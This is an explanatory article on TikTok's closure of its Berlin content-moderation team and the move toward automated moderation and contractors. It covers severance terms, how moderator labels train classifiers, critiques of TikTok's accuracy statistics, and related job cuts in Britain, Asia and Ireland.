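Even at Germany's 2025 minimum wage of €12.82 an hour, the three years of full-time pay ver.di had asked for would have come to about €80,000, nearly five times the minimum payment. The moderators' salaries are not public, but the gap would have been wider for anyone earning more than the minimum wage.

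The plan looks better against the usual yardstick of half a month's pay per year of service. For four years' service, that would exceed €17,000 only for someone earning more than €8,500 a month. It is impossible to tell how much of the plan the strikes achieved, because the works council could have forced TikTok to accept a social plan even without strikes. ver.di's demand for more notice was met only in part, and only for employees whose residence status was at risk.

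The bonus for not suing also affects the third route, through the courts. German case law does not allow a social plan to make severance itself conditional on giving up a lawsuit, but an employer may offer extra money to workers who don't sue. A moderator who received a dismissal letter had three weeks to choose between the bonus and a case with an uncertain result.

TikTok sent the letters around the time the terms became known. According to ver.di, some went to employees on parental leave, whom an employer can dismiss only with special permission from the state authorities. It is not publicly known whether TikTok had that permission. ver.di then ended the dispute without a collective agreement.

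About 150 people were to lose their jobs under the final plan, but TikTok has not published how many left or when the department closed. The closing date cannot be worked out from the letters alone, because notice periods vary. The statutory minimum for someone with two to five years' service is one month's notice, expiring at the end of a calendar month, so some contracts could have ended within weeks. Contractual terms and the extensions for residence permits would have kept others employed for longer. No rulings on lawsuits by the dismissed moderators were public by early December 2026.

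## The AI and contractors that were to replace the Berlin moderators

TikTok planned to replace its Berlin staff by relying more on the software and outsourcing companies that already moderated for it. The names of the companies that took over the German work are not public.

Most German-language moderation probably took place outside Berlin even before the closure. Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had 597 German-language moderators in the first half of 2024. The Berlin department had about 150 employees a year later, and some of them covered other languages.

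### Did the moderators train their replacement?

The strikers' slogan referred to the AI training they did in the months before the strike. Zimmermann and Davies make a larger claim, that the moderators spent years training the algorithm without knowing that it was meant to replace them. Both can be true, because ordinary moderation produces training data. The details of TikTok's software are not public, but systems of this kind generally work as follows:

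1. A moderator watches a video and either selects the rule it breaks or approves it. This decision becomes the video's label.
2. Engineers use a large number of labelled videos to train a classifier, a program that predicts which label a moderator would choose.
3. The classifier scores each new upload. The platform automatically removes videos with very high scores and sends the doubtful ones to a moderator.
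4. The moderator's decisions on doubtful videos go back into the training data. They are especially useful because they cover the cases the classifier finds hardest.

In its EU filing for the first half of 2024, TikTok confirmed in general terms that moderators help improve its machine-learning tools by providing feedback. This does not confirm that TikTok used the Berlin team's labels to prepare for closing the department, or that it planned to when it hired them. The evidence for the special training work in 2025 comes from the workers' side.

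The Berlin staff were a small part of a worldwide workforce, so they could have supplied only a small part of the training data, though probably a larger share of the German examples. Moderators elsewhere have made the same complaint. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) reports that nobody told moderators for the two platforms why they had to watch such material for years.

A classifier also needs new labels after its first training, because slang, symbols and political references change. Contractors can supply these labels, which may be one reason TikTok's plan did not rely on AI alone.

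### What the automated share leaves out

TikTok often cites the share of removals that its software handles without a human. In the EU this was 93.8% in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today, and 94.1% in the first half of 2026. The worldwide figures vary more. TikTok's numbers for the last quarter of 2025 work out at 87%, while the company gave 91% in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’*. For the second quarter of 2026, Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports more than 97% of 188 million videos. Part of this rise may come from counting videos that software detected but a person removed.

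All these percentages cover only videos that TikTok removed. Suppose users upload 1,000 harmful videos. Software removes 900, moderators remove 60, and 40 stay online. The automated share is then about 94%. If the platform dismisses every moderator and the software stays the same, 100 harmful videos remain online, but the automated share rises to 100%. The software's mistakes also raise the share, because each harmless video it deletes counts as an automated removal.

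Precision and recall are more useful measures. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of all violations that the system caught. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) gives TikTok's own figures for the second half of 2025 as 97.6% precision and 93.8% recall. At that precision, about 2.5 million of the roughly 105 million automated removals in the EU were wrong.

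The recall figure is the same as the automated share of removals for the same period. If TikTok derived one from the other, it counted a violation as missed only when a moderator later removed it, and left out harmful videos that nobody found. TikTok's overall accuracy of 91.8% also suggests this, because it can be lower than both precision and recall only if nearly everything in the sample broke the rules, whereas TikTok removes about 0.5% of all uploads.

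*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta employees, argues that successful appeals give a minimum number of wrongful removals. Many users never appeal, so the true number can be higher. Likewise, the videos that a platform removes after users report them give a minimum number of violations it had missed.

TikTok restored 8.4 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, equal to 4.8% of those it removed. That is twice the 2.4% error rate implied by its EU precision figure. The comparison does not prove the EU figure wrong, because the two numbers cover different regions and kinds of content, and TikTok may have removed some of the restored videos in an earlier quarter. Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, described in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparenzbericht* (2026), accepts cases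 about TikTok.

### Before and after the Berlin closure

TikTok has changed its definition of an error more than once. Its *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023 counted videos and ads reinstated after an appeal, and gave an error rate of about 6%. The report for the following quarter counted overturned enforcement decisions, and gave a rate of 1.4%. Social Media Today reported an accuracy of 99.1% for the second half of 2024, and TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 99.2% for the first half of 2025.

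The next figure was the 97.6% for the second half of 2025, so the reported error rate tripled during the half-year of the Berlin strikes. The closure probably does not explain the increase, because the general dismissal letters did not go out until the social plan was in place. TikTok probably changed its calculation to fit new EU reporting templates, which took effect on 1 July 2025.

The number of removals is also hard to compare. It rose from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025 to 112 million in the second, but Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* notes that the later total included comments for the first time. The second half of 2025 is easier to compare with the first half of 2026, when removals fell to 104 million. That could mean there were fewer violations or that more were missed.

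TikTok had about 860 German-speaking moderators in September 2023, as Euronews reported, then 837 at the end of that year and 597 in the first half of 2024. Between the last two counts, the English, French and German teams together shrank by 1,092 people, while the group that reviews profiles and photos in no particular language grew by 1,095. TikTok therefore seems to have reclassified most of these jobs rather than cut them.

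Coverage of the later filings gives only the total number of moderators in the EU. TikTok still had about 5,800 at the end of 2024, and most of the decline since early that year came after that point. By late 2025 it had 3,674, and it added 64 in the following six months, according to Social Media Today. The Berlin closure could explain only a small part of the decline.

It is also hard to tell whether moderation in German got worse. EU rules require accuracy figures for each official language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok supplied them by country. A figure for Germany mixes videos in German with those in Turkish, Arabic and other languages. The EU's public database of moderation decisions lacks language data, according to *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million entries. The database also does not match TikTok's reports. For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported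 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative for violations of its terms, but the database has only 169.2 million.

Some of TikTok's figures support its case for automation. Its software detected 90% of violations related to mental and behavioural health in the first half of 2025, up from 49% in 2023, according to Social Media Today. For youth safety, the share rose from 38% to 77%. These percentages count only the violations that TikTok knows about.

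### What moderators and outside testers found

Sarah Tegge, the Berlin moderator, told Zimmermann and Davies that "AI can't do this job well". Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok in London for three years, told Elton what moderators have to catch after the software has screened the videos: pornography, terrorist material, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. Both are in dispute with TikTok, and Ouazar is suing the company. Their testimony shows what kinds of video got past the software, but not how often that happened or whether contractors would catch fewer of them.

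German-language moderation also had gaps while the Berlin team was still working. HateAid, a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, tested how platforms responded to reports of illegal posts up to August 2025. According to HateAid's *Recht ohne Reichweite*, TikTok's removal rate had improved slightly but was still low. The test cannot distinguish mistakes made by software from those made by people.

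### The Berlin Senate's answer

Christoph Wapler, a Green member of Berlin's parliament, also asked the Senate, the state government, what the closure would mean for users. The Senate knew of the plan only from the press. It replied in August 2025 that the European Commission was the authority responsible if TikTok failed to meet its obligations under the Digital Services Act, which include providing a system for reporting illegal content and taking measures to reduce the platform's risks.

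The Senate saw no immediate need to act on the use of AI as long as TikTok complied with the law. Germany's state media authorities use AI to find and pre-sort suspicious posts, but believe a human should always decide whether a post is illegal. The Senate pointed out that no law requires a human decision.

Wapler also asked how a company should prove that AI moderates as well and as safely as people do. The Senate referred him to its earlier answers, which give no method for proving this. The Senate considered well-trained AI useful for working conditions because it can filter out violent images before a person has to see them. TikTok similarly claims that AI tools reduced its moderators' exposure to graphic content by 76% in a year. In the previous five years, Berlin's workplace safety authority had inspected only one company that employs moderators.

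The European Commission has since acted against TikTok over a different matter. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that minors' accounts were not safe enough, partly because minors can make them public, according to its *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

### Cuts in Britain, Asia and Ireland

TikTok was moving moderation work between countries before it closed the Berlin department. A British moderator facing redundancy in 2024 said some jobs had already gone to countries with much lower pay, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024).

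On 22 August 2025, a month after the first Berlin strike, TikTok announced redundancies in London. Hundreds of the trust and safety staff there belonged to a branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and were campaigning for recognition, according to CWU's *Tiktok Moderator Redundancies “Union Busting” And “Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* reports that the union was preparing a ballot at the time. More than 400 jobs were at risk, according to TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs*, an open letter asking a parliamentary committee to investigate.

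Three former employees took TikTok to an employment tribunal, alleging that it had made the cuts to stop the union. Stella Caram of Foxglove, a non-profit that supports the workers, pointed out in Workplace Journal's *TikTok faces legal action over unlawful union busting in London* (2025) that TikTok had promised in June to hire hundreds more moderators. TikTok called the claim "baseless" and said that AI had changed how moderation works.

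Four former workers then brought a second case. It concerns 11 quality analysts, all union members, whose redundancies TikTok confirmed on 1 December 2025. Union members had applied to join a new team, but TikTok chose people outside the union, according to Workplace Journal's *TikTok hit with second lawsuit over union member redundancies* (2026). The former workers were still fighting their dismissals in November 2026.

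TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore in July 2026 but did not say how many. It again gave the move to central hubs, not AI, as the reason (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). TikTok does not recognize a union in Singapore, so the Creative Media and Publishing Union could help only individual members. Employees in Malaysia also lost their jobs. The reported cuts of more than 450 people in Indonesia were in the technology unit of TikTok's shopping business, not in moderation.

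**Ireland.** Dublin is one of TikTok's trust and safety hubs, but it lost jobs too. On 1 July 2026 TikTok put 667 positions there at risk, according to *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026). It planned about 320 new posts and gave the net loss as about 300, though cutting 667 jobs and adding 320 would mean a net loss of nearly 350. Most of the cuts were in trust and safety (Eurofound, 2026). TikTok told staff that it would restructure its AI data service and operations team and move quality assurance to other regional hubs (The Next Web, 2026), so at least part of the Dublin work was going to people elsewhere.

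According to Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok*, Ireland's Communications Workers' Union (separate from the British union) asked TikTok to save many more of the jobs and called for stronger regulation. By mid-August the planned net loss was still about 300 jobs. TikTok was offering departing staff a lump sum that included a month's pay for each year of service, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). That rate is twice the usual German yardstick, but there is no evidence that the union negotiated it.

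Announced cuts do not always go through in full. TikTok also put about 300 Dublin jobs at risk in March 2025, but by September Eurofound expected only about 30 people to leave and noted that the company was hiring for 70 positions. According to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025), Irish unions disputed that the cuts had stopped and accused TikTok of dismissing people in small, "quiet" batches. On 15 September 2026, weeks after the summer round, TikTok told its Dublin staff it planned more lay-offs, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).
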